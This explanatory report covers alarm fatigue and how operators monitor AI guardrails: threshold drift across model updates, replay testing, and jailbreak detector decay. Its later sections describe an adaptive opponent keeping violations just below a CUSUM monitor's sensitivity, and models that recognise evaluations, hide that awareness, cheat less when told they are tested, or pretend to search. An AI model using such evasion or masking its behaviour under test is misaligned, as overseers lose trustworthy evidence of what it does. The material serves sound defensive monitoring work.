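For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87.1% of clinical alarms needed no action, compared with 99.0% on the general ward. They then estimated how the response time of nurses outside the room to potentially critical alarms varied with the number of needless alarms the same patient's monitor had raised in the previous two hours.

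| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These figures come from a statistical model. In the raw data, the median response on the ward was fastest in the group with the most alarms, though that group's slowest responses were much slower than those in the other groups. The study was also too small to adjust for workload.

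Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a larger study by some of the same researchers, in which needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The study covered 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. Nurses who cared for one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two, so workload may explain part of the earlier result.

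The larger study does not show that false alarms are harmless. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They also responded about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention. The researchers theorize that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be serious. If so, nurses' response times depend on an alarm's long-term record. A comparison of two-hour periods would miss that effect, because every nurse in the study had worked with unreliable alarms for months or years.

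In the running example, two real changes a year would account for about 19% of alarms at *h* = 5 and 83% at *h* = 8, so staff have much more reason to take an alarm seriously at *h* = 8.

Useful alerts are far rarer in network security. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million network alerts from a research centre's security team. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% were linked to successful attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes such ratios mainly to real attacks being rare.

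Analysts cannot investigate all of these alerts. *SherAgent* (2026) found that they need 10 to 20 minutes for a serious alert. At 10 minutes each, the alerts from one of the research centre's quietest days would take 4,000 hours of work, and the team has only nine people. Software handles some of the alerts, but the team has to leave most of the rest uninvestigated.

### Why alarm levels tend to loosen

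Staff notice every false alarm because it interrupts their work, but they learn of a missed fault only if somebody finds it by other means. As a result, almost all the pressure on an alarm level is to set it so that the alarm goes off less often.

When a security rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst can add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them (1,642 times versus 304). An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only protection against a type of attack as on other rules.

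Many of these exclusions may be right, and the study does not measure how many attacks they let through. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that bad exclusions would survive because analysts usually review a rule in response to an alarm, and an exclusion removes the alarms that would have prompted the review.

The air traffic system on Guam, for example, had a low-altitude warning that staff disabled across nearly all of the local airspace to stop nuisance alerts. According to *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the settings dated from March 1993, and investigators discovered them only after Korean Air Flight 801 crashed on its approach in August 1997. The investigation concluded that a working system would have sounded a warning about 64 seconds before impact, according to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

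An operator may also loosen alarms because it lacks staff. FinCEN (2018), the US agency that enforces rules against money laundering, found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could generate. The bank tested transactions just below its alert thresholds and concluded that it was missing many suspicious ones. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), the bank then stopped the tests because it could not investigate more alerts. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty.

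Operators can counter this pressure by giving every exclusion and raised threshold an expiry date, after which the old setting returns unless someone renews the change with fresh evidence. The record should include the reason for the change and an estimate of which problems it could hide, since a later reviewer will otherwise be afraid to reverse it.

### Early alarms, rare alarms and two levels

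Some operators may prefer alarms that go off early and prompt a check that takes little effort, such as labelling another hundred conversations. Early warnings limit the harm, but staff may stop doing the checks properly when nearly all of them find nothing. Other operators may prefer rare alarms that prompt firm action, such as rolling back an update at once. People are more likely to trust rare alarms, but a slow decline can do a lot of damage before one goes off. The choice depends mostly on how much effort a first check takes and whether the response disrupts users.

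An operator can get much of the benefit of both a low and a high alarm threshold by using two alarm levels. In the running example, the operator could begin extra labelling when the CUSUM score reaches 5 and call an engineer only when it reaches 8. For the extra labelling, people would start labelling the 400 conversations in that day's band that they normally leave unlabelled, and stop when the score reaches 8 or returns to 0.

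If the band rate has risen to 8%, the score needs about 57 more labels to climb from 5 to 8. People can provide these in an hour instead of over the next half day or so, which prevents about 16 misses. If nothing has changed, the score returns to 0 about 95% of the time, after roughly 140 labels. The operator therefore calls an engineer unnecessarily only about once every 2.4 years. The faster detection takes about 20 hours of labelling a year.

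Weak signals from different monitors can also count towards a shared alarm. Security teams call this risk-based alerting. A crashed program, a new user account and unusually heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day deserve attention. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of alerts. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, whether it came at irregular times, and how many other alerts and types of alert occurred nearby. On average, this score ranked a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone.

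That is good evidence for combining signals, but most of the data came from test networks, and the study measured the ranking of alerts, not the work of real analysts. There is less evidence for tiered alerts in hospitals. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown they are feasible.

A two-level alarm system can fail if nobody reads the lower-level alarms. Each lower-level alarm should therefore start the extra labelling automatically, and several about the same clause within a month should alert a person even if none reached the higher level.

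### Planting changes to test the alarms

A monitor that never raises a false alarm may also be unable to detect anything. In Singh's simulation, MMD had very few false alarms. Singh then introduced a real change by gradually shifting people's ages by up to 20 years. With 200 items a day, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the largest shift began, and PSI on 84%. MMD raised none at any size of shift. Its default settings were unsuitable for detecting a change in a single column, and nobody could have learned this from its low false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues found that 4 of 11 successful attacks could not be detected from the network alerts, which they knew only because the security team had investigated those attacks separately.

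A guardrail's operator can test its monitoring by planting changes that don't weaken the protection of real users. For example, it can replace 6 of the 100 conversations in each day's band sample with known violations, marked as passed by the guardrail. The band rate then appears to rise from 2% to about 8%. The labellers and the engineers on call should not know about the test. CUSUM at *h* = 8 should raise an alarm after 1.3 days on average, so if an engineer responds only after five days, most of the delay comes from the labelling, the alert system or the staff. For monitors that use scores instead of labels, the operator can run a deliberately damaged copy of the guardrail on stored traffic and send its scores to the monitor.

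The planted changes should include the smallest one that the operator wants to catch, because any monitor looks good when tested only on large ones. They should also vary by clause and language. Even so, they only test for faults that somebody thought of. The operator has to record every planted item and exclude it from the error estimates afterwards.

Measuring detection precisely takes many tests. If the alarms catch all 20 of 20 planted changes, the operator can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 14% of changes like these. The operator can test the statistics hundreds of times on stored data, but tests of the staff have to happen live. Four live tests a year would outnumber the two real changes in the example, and engineers might start to assume that any alarm is a drill. To prevent this, the operator can require the same first steps for every alarm and reveal that an alarm was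 a drill only after the engineers have completed those steps.

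## Checking the guardrail when the software beneath it changes

CUSUM and the betting tests are designed to detect a change that could come at any time, but many changes happen at a specific time, such as when the operator moves to a new model version, rewrites the guardrail's prompt, or lowers a token limit to save money. A vendor's unannounced update also happens at a specific time, even if the operator doesn't know when. For changes like these, the operator can compare the old and new versions directly by running the same stored items through both, ideally before anyone uses the new one.

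### Comparing two versions item by item

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains why this comparison is so sensitive. The paper examines whether language models lose accuracy when engineers modify them to run faster. Most test items come out the same way under both versions, so only the items that flip help show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. Checking the flips against these even odds is an exact form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

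Suppose the operator has stored 300 past violations. The old version of the guardrail blocks 270 of them (90%) and the new version blocks 258 (86%). If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 7% of the time. But both versions were tested on the same violations, so the operator can compare them case by case. The new version misses 15 violations the old one caught and catches 3 the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do worse on at least 15 of these 18 cases only 0.4% of the time, so it is almost certainly worse. With this test, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to real degradation.

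Live monitoring would take far longer. In the running example, a fall in recall from 90% to 86% adds four misses a day, and even the CUSUM designed to detect a small rise would typically take more than a month to raise an alarm. A single comparison at the time of the update also avoids the problem of repeated significance tests, and if the result is bad, the operator already knows what changed.

### A frozen threshold across 16 model updates

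Shire and Kim's guardrail was a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations and blocks a prompt if the sum reaches a threshold. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and froze it at a 1% false-positive rate. They then tested 16 updates between public models. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, which gave 18 headline cases, or "cells".

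They called a cell damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, a threshold they chose after seeing the first scores. Eleven of the 18 cells were damaged. The rate rose in ten of them, and the largest rise was the one mentioned earlier, from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the eleventh, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, the guardrail blocked only about a twentieth as many harmless prompts as before. The share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, but an operator who tracked only complaints might have taken the change for an improvement.

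In none of the 18 cells did AUROC move by more than 0.0058, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The count of eleven probably overstates the risk for most operators. In the first phase of the study, every update started from a base model, which only continues text, and most replaced it with a version trained to chat. The worst case was one of these, but few companies would run a chatbot on a base model and then switch to a chat version. Eight of the other updates went from one chat model to another. Two of those did damage, the Mistral update and the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which raised the false-positive rate about 2.3-fold. Four smaller steps of further training changed the rate by at most 22%. Eight updates are too few to estimate the risk reliably, but damage in two of them is enough to justify a test that takes minutes.

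An average can also hide a large increase in errors on one kind of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before. A test set therefore needs a separate group of such prompts.

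### Why AUROC hardly moved

AUROC measures how often a violating item scores higher than an acceptable one, across all such pairs, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The table shows five acceptable and four violating items under a guardrail that blocks at a score of 7.

| | Acceptable items | Violating items | AUROC | Acceptable items blocked | Violating items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
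| Before the update | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 95% | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| All scores rise by 2 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12 | 95% | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| All scores fall by 2 | −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 95% | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

The violating item scores higher in 19 of the 20 pairs in every row, because adding the same number to all scores doesn't change their order. But the threshold stays at 7, so the guardrail blocks different items.

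Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. If acceptable items' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that blocks 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. If the spread also grows by a fifth, the rate reaches 6.4%. For 120 cells where the rate had clearly moved, Shire and Kim checked whether such a calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change. It did in 32 cells when it used only the shift in the average, and in 103 when it also used the change in spread.

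### Which checks find the damage

The same calculation can serve as a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps a set of acceptable prompts, scores them with the updated model, and computes their average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. With the old threshold *T*, the estimate is

estimated false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The check raises an alarm if the estimate is at least twice or at most half what the formula gave for the old scores.

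Shire and Kim compared this estimated-rate check with four others on 156 cells from the first phase, in which probes read many layers of the models. One of those four, the AUROC rule, raises an alarm if AUROC drops by at least five percentage points or ends up below 70%.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
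| Direct count of stored acceptable prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| The confidence method by Garg and colleagues | 47.9% | More than 89.8% |

The KS test found the most damage but also raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates. The direct count did about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain to a manager. With 1,000 stored prompts, the count depends on only about ten that score above the threshold, but an operator with plenty of traffic can store more.

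The AUROC rule uses criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan froze probes on two models, then applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save money, lowered AUROC by five points or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, drops of this size were most common in probes for personal information (57% of cases) and least common in probes for prompts that a model should refuse (8%).

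The studies used different models, data and training, so it is unclear why AUROC fell so much more often in Duan's. An operator should measure both AUROC and the false-positive rate, because they call for different responses. If AUROC is stable but the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC has dropped, the guardrail has become worse at telling violations from acceptable items, and a new threshold is unlikely to restore both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

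### Re-setting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator scores the stored acceptable prompts with the updated model and picks the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine first-phase cells where Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Resetting the threshold to restore the false-alarm rate does not necessarily restore the miss rate. In the worst-hit cell, the guardrail caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. It caught 79.1% afterwards, but only because it blocked far more prompts of every kind. With the new threshold it caught 35.1%, less than before the update. On the other dataset, the same update lowered the figure from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cells, the guardrail caught about as many harmful prompts as before or more. An operator needs known violations to tell these outcomes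 apart, because testing only acceptable prompts doesn't measure the miss rate. With 300 known violations, the operator can measure a miss rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

A larger acceptable set also makes the new threshold more precise. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. People need to label only the 200 or so conversations that the updated guardrail scores highest, and remove any violations. A random sample of 10,000 from the running example's traffic contains about ten violations, and these affect the threshold only if they score near the top.

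These prompts have to come from the operator's own traffic, and only a small trusted group should be able to edit them. Skipping the stored set and choosing a threshold that blocks the same share of live traffic as before can miss most harmful prompts if they become more common. Shire and Kim tested this for a case where harmful prompts rose from 1% of traffic before the update to 5% after it. The guardrail then caught only 20% to 32% of them, because the share of traffic it blocked stayed fixed while the share that was harmful grew.

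### Embedding drift in a simulation

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* tried to imitate model updates by adding noise to embeddings, and these simulated changes did far more damage. Noise of size 0.01 did little harm to a classifier for toxic news comments. At slightly more than 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, yet the classifier assigned more than 80% confidence to 72% of its mistakes.

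The paper equates noise of size 0.02 with a rotation of about one degree, but its formula for random noise implies roughly 30 degrees. Noise of that size in each of an embedding's 896 numbers adds up to 0.02 × √896, or about 60% of the embedding's length. According to an appendix, real updates may also cause a different kind of drift. The real updates in Shire and Kim's headline cells left AUROC almost unchanged, and even Duan's fine-tuning typically lowered it by only four to six points. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that ordinary updates cause a collapse.

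### Monitors that run out of tokens

A new token limit can break a guardrail even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Leong noticed this by accident while screening language models as safety monitors. With a limit of 16 tokens, 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as maximally dangerous, including harmless ones. Many of them had run out of tokens before answering, and the software scored empty replies as 1.0, meaning unsafe, by default. Leong had first suspected a side effect of how companies train these models.

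That default causes false alarms, which people notice, whereas the opposite default would have let every prompt through. When Leong raised the limit to 500 tokens, the three models that had returned no valid scores at 16 tokens gave valid scores in 299 of 300 attempts and separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

Between these limits, a monitor may fail mainly on the prompts that matter most. Leong measured how many tokens OpenAI's o3 needed before it usually returned a score.

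| Tokens needed by o3 | Simple harmless prompts | Harmful prompts with a computer-generated suffix |
|---|---|---|
| For half of replies to be valid | 46 | 117 |
| For 90% of replies to be valid | 59 | 164 |

Suppose an operator tests only harmless prompts and sets the limit at 59 tokens. 90% of harmless prompts would get a score, but by Leong's fitted curve only about 6% of the harmful ones would. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so harmfulness may not be why o3 needed more tokens. Leong also measured these curves for only one model. Even so, the software should record an empty or unreadable reply as a failure, retry with a higher limit, and hold the conversation if that fails too. The operator should also test each new limit on long and harmful prompts.

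### Fixed test sets and unannounced updates

A fixed test set can reveal an unannounced update, just as Li's anchor set reveals a change in the judge. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used this approach in 2023 to track how ChatGPT's answers changed over time.

Hidden changes appear to be fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 rented models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. For each check, they sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. They then tested whether the average probabilities had changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions.

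Only 23% of the models available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, so that even a tiny change in the model changes which one ranks first. The researchers easily found such prompts for most of the models they tested.

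Both methods can show that a model has changed but not whether a guardrail has become worse, so they are most useful for deciding when to run the full test set. In the running example, this set might contain 2,000 acceptable conversations, including several hundred that sound dangerous, and 300 violations spread over the policy's clauses. At the price per call that Li measured for a strong judge, running all 2,300 items costs less than $4.

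A flipped decision doesn't always indicate an update. Kübler and colleagues point out that language models can give different answers to the same prompt depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The operator can run the set several times on an unchanged system to learn how many flips are normal. This variation may be too small to matter for a probe. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, the probe's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

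A fixed set says little about users who behave differently from those who supplied its items, and it becomes less representative as it ages.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded traffic contains people's real requests, including kinds that nobody thought to put in a test set. Suppose the operator in the running example replays one day's 100,000 conversations through an updated guardrail. The update has lowered recall from 90% to 60%. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but the guardrail now blocks 200 acceptable conversations that it used to pass and passes 200 other acceptable ones that it used to block.

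Total blocks fall by only 30, but 430 decisions have changed. The operator can have people label only the 230 conversations that the old version blocked and the new one passes. In under four hours, they find 30 violations that the update would let through. Replay doesn't detect violations that both versions miss, so the operator still needs audit samples to estimate the miss rate.

The best evidence on the accuracy of replay comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave. They took random conversations from the previous version, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After each launch, the researchers applied the same judge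 to real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

Replay was good at predicting whether problems would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of the model using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the real rate was 35.2.

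On average, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for eight. Replay therefore helps mainly when an update has substantially changed how often the model misbehaves.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without these differences. Web searches and files are particularly hard to reproduce because they change between the original conversation and the replay. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

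These figures describe a model's misbehaviour, not a guardrail's errors. A guardrail that reads only users' messages should be easier to replay accurately, because the recorded message is exactly what the new version would have received. Replaying one that reads the model's replies involves the same difficulties as OpenAI's study, because a new model has to write new replies first.

### A procedure for updates

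1. Pin the version of every component that can affect a score, including the model, the guardrail, its prompt, the token limit and the software that shortens long inputs. A vendor's version number is not proof that nothing has changed, as the Azure filter showed.
2. Run the fixed test set every day and store the score of each item, not just the totals. The old scores are needed for an item-by-item comparison, and a vendor may not keep the old version available.
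3. Before a planned update, run the set through both versions and compare the false-positive and miss rates at the threshold that will be in use. For the running example, the update fails if the false-positive rate exceeds 1.5% or the miss rate exceeds 15%, even if AUROC is unchanged.
4. Replay at least one recent day of traffic and label the conversations that only the old version blocked. Label a sample of those that only the new version blocks.
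5. Count empty and unreadable outputs separately for acceptable and violating items. Any increase should stop the update until someone explains it.
6. If the threshold has to move, re-set it on the stored acceptable prompts, then measure the miss rate again on the stored violations.

After the launch, monitors that compare scores with the reference period need a new reference, because an update can shift every score without causing harm if the threshold is set correctly. The limits on misses and over-blocking should stay the same, because resetting them with each update could hide a slow decline, as monthly baselines can.

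## Keeping tests current when users and attackers adapt

A fixed test set is useful after an update because its items stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the system. For the same reason, it can't show that users have changed. If the guardrail and the test set are both the same as they were at approval, the score will be the same too, even if users now behave differently.

In the running example, the guardrail catches 270 of the 300 stored violations, or 90%. Suppose that a year later 30% of live violations are of a kind nobody had seen at approval, and the guardrail catches only 20% of those. Its recall on live traffic has fallen to 69% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%), but its recall on the stored set is still 90%.

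The guardrail causes some of the change, because people it blocks try again. Suppose 100 people a day each attempt one violation. The guardrail blocks 90 of them, half of those rephrase their request once, and a fifth of the 45 new attempts succeed. There are now 145 violating conversations a day, of which the guardrail blocks 126 and misses 19. Misses have nearly doubled, but the miss rate is 13%, within the 15% limit, and total blocks have risen by 36, about one standard deviation. The problem is clearer if the operator counts people instead of conversations, since 19 of the 100 now get what they wanted, up from 10.

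### New habits and deliberate evasion

Most users who change their behaviour aren't trying to get around anything. They pick up new slang, write in other languages, or start using a chatbot for homework or legal questions. A much smaller group wants something the policy forbids and looks for wordings that get through. The two groups tend to affect an operator's signals differently:

| Signal | New habits | Deliberate evasion |
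|---|---|---|
| Monitors of inputs and scores | Often raise an alarm, even if nothing is wrong | Often stay quiet, because few conversations change |
| Block rate | Can move either way | Rises while people experiment, then falls once they succeed |
| Appeals | Rise if the guardrail blocks a new harmless use | Hardly change |
| Labels from just below the threshold | Show many of the new errors | Miss attempts that score low |
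| Random labels from all other passed traffic | Show common errors | Show new misses, but slowly |

If the guardrail blocks fewer conversations under one policy clause after engineers retrain it, users may have given up or found wording that gets past it. To tell which, the operator needs labels on conversations the guardrail let through.

### How fast detectors decay

The best measurements of decay under attack come from *JailbreaksOverTime*. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where people voted on which ones worked, sampling ten for each day. They sampled partly by total votes, to imitate novices, and partly by how fast the votes were rising, to imitate people who follow the latest methods.

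The detector described earlier, whose misses rose from 2 to 55 in every 1,000 attacks, was trained on the first month's data and then frozen. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught an average of 95.8% of attacks over the test period. A version retrained every week with correct labels caught 99.7%. A third version, retrained every week on its own classifications, also caught 99.7% and needed no human labels after the first month.

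Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because attacks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's. The data made this easier than it might be in practice. The 3,000 sampled attacks used only 76 different jailbreak texts, so each text appeared about 40 times on average, with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. If an attacker finds a wording that the detector labels harmless, the weekly retraining will add it to the harmless examples and reinforce the mistake.

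They therefore built a second method, which tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other harmful requests too. It missed 4.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. They suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms for automatic retraining.

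Classifiers for abusive language also become less accurate over time, even though most commenters aren't studying the classifier. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on text written long before or after the training data. The size of the drop depends on the data. For example, the classifier Xin and colleagues tested on news comments still caught almost as many toxic comments as intended.

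*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) attributes most of the decay to changes of topic. The effect was larger in datasets that covered a longer period and in those collected by searching for keywords, especially the names of events. But the study examined only changes of topic, so it can't show how much new slang or new meanings of existing words contribute.

Standard testing practice can hide this decay before launch. Engineers usually split their labelled data at random into training and test sets. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of German news comments, points out that this assumes language doesn't change over time. If a scandal dominates the comments in March, a random split puts March comments in both sets, and the classifier is tested on a topic it was trained on. An operator gets a more realistic estimate by training on the earlier months and testing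 on the latest ones.

### What a patient opponent can get past a monitor

An opponent who knows about the monitor can do more harm than one who ignores it. Inderjeet Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much more. The simplest case is an operator who tests a system, approves it and stops checking. The opponent does nothing until the approval and then starts. No test before approval can detect this, however strict it is, because until then the system behaves exactly as it would without an opponent. If the violation rate then rises from *p* to *v*, the expected number of extra violations over *H* unchecked episodes is

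extra violations = *H* · (*v* − *p*)

In the running example, an episode is one of the 500 daily conversations in the band just below the threshold. If misses rise from 2% to 8% of these conversations, that adds 30 misses a day, or almost 11,000 a year.

Continued monitoring lowers this total, but a test designed for one size of rise can miss smaller ones. The score of the CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 8% tends to climb only when the band rate exceeds about 4.4%. Singh proves that a similar test, whose score has no floor at zero, can let extra violations accumulate in proportion to *H* if the opponent stays below a similar limit. CUSUM does better because its score never falls below zero, so a chance cluster of misses eventually triggers an alarm. The table shows how long this takes at *h* = 8.

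| Band rate the opponent maintains | Extra misses a day | Average days until an alarm | Extra misses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30 | 1.3 | 40 |
| 4% | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 3% | 5 | 53 | 260 |
| 2.3% | 1.5 | 317 | 480 |
| 2.1% | 0.5 | 610 | 300 |

The most harmful strategy against this monitor is to raise the band rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Before the alarm goes off, this gets about 12 times as many extra violations through as a jump to 8% would. The test still controls false alarms, but that doesn't help here. When the alarm finally goes off, the investigating engineer will find a band rate close to normal and will probably record another false alarm.

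An operator can limit the damage from every strategy at once by betting on many possible rates instead of one. Singh divides the monitor's starting wealth of 1 equally among *H* bets, each on a different violation rate above the normal rate *p*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose that after *H* episodes there have been *x* more violations than normal. The bet on the rate closest to the one that occurred has then multiplied by at least about e<sup>2*x*²/*H*</sup>. It started with 1/*H*, and if the monitor has not raised an alarm, the total wealth is still below 1/*α*, where *α* is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. Therefore

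(1/*H*) · e<sup>2*x*²/*H*</sup> < 1/*α*, which gives *x* < √(½ · *H* · ln(*H*/*α*))

The full result adds correction terms, which are larger when violations are rare. Whatever the opponent does, the excess that can pass without an alarm grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so quadrupling *H* only roughly doubles it.

Calculating the growth of the bets directly is better because this formula is loose for rare violations. With 100 labels a day from the band and an *α* of 5%, at most about 40 extra misses can appear among the 3,000 labels of a 30-day period before an alarm. Over 120 days, the limit is about 80 among 12,000 labels. The labels cover a fifth of the band, so these limits correspond to roughly 200 and 400 extra misses in the whole band.

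Singh tested both kinds of monitor on a simulated banking assistant, against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Without monitoring, the attacker caused an average of 12 violations in 24 tasks. The monitor with one fixed bet reduced this to 4.71, and the one with many bets reduced it to 3.81. Part of the reduction came from shutting the assistant down. Under the monitor with many bets, it completed only about 12 tasks on average, so violations per completed task fell less, from 50% to about 31%.

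A guardrail's operator would get a weaker guarantee, because the proof assumes a trustworthy label for every episode, a known upper limit on the normal rate, and a permanent shutdown at the first alarm. Few companies would permanently shut down a public chatbot over one alarm. The guarantee also covers only labeled traffic, and people label very little outside the band.

Unlike this opponent, most attackers probably act separately and share what works. A successful method then spreads and the violation rate jumps, which CUSUM detects quickly. The calculation matters more for clauses where one well-resourced group could do great harm with a few successes, which is another reason to investigate every confirmed miss under those clauses.

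### Models that recognise a test

Language models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The news report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

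The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it changed its behaviour. But a model may also suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier test by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Researchers disagree about how a model's results change when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results, which the post describes as very tentative, suggest that tests make a model look safer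 than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test didn't significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions.

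These findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the hint more than to the fact of being tested. In any case, an operator can't correct test scores by a fixed amount, because the scores can be too high or too low. Anthropic's own audit doesn't show the direction of the error either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

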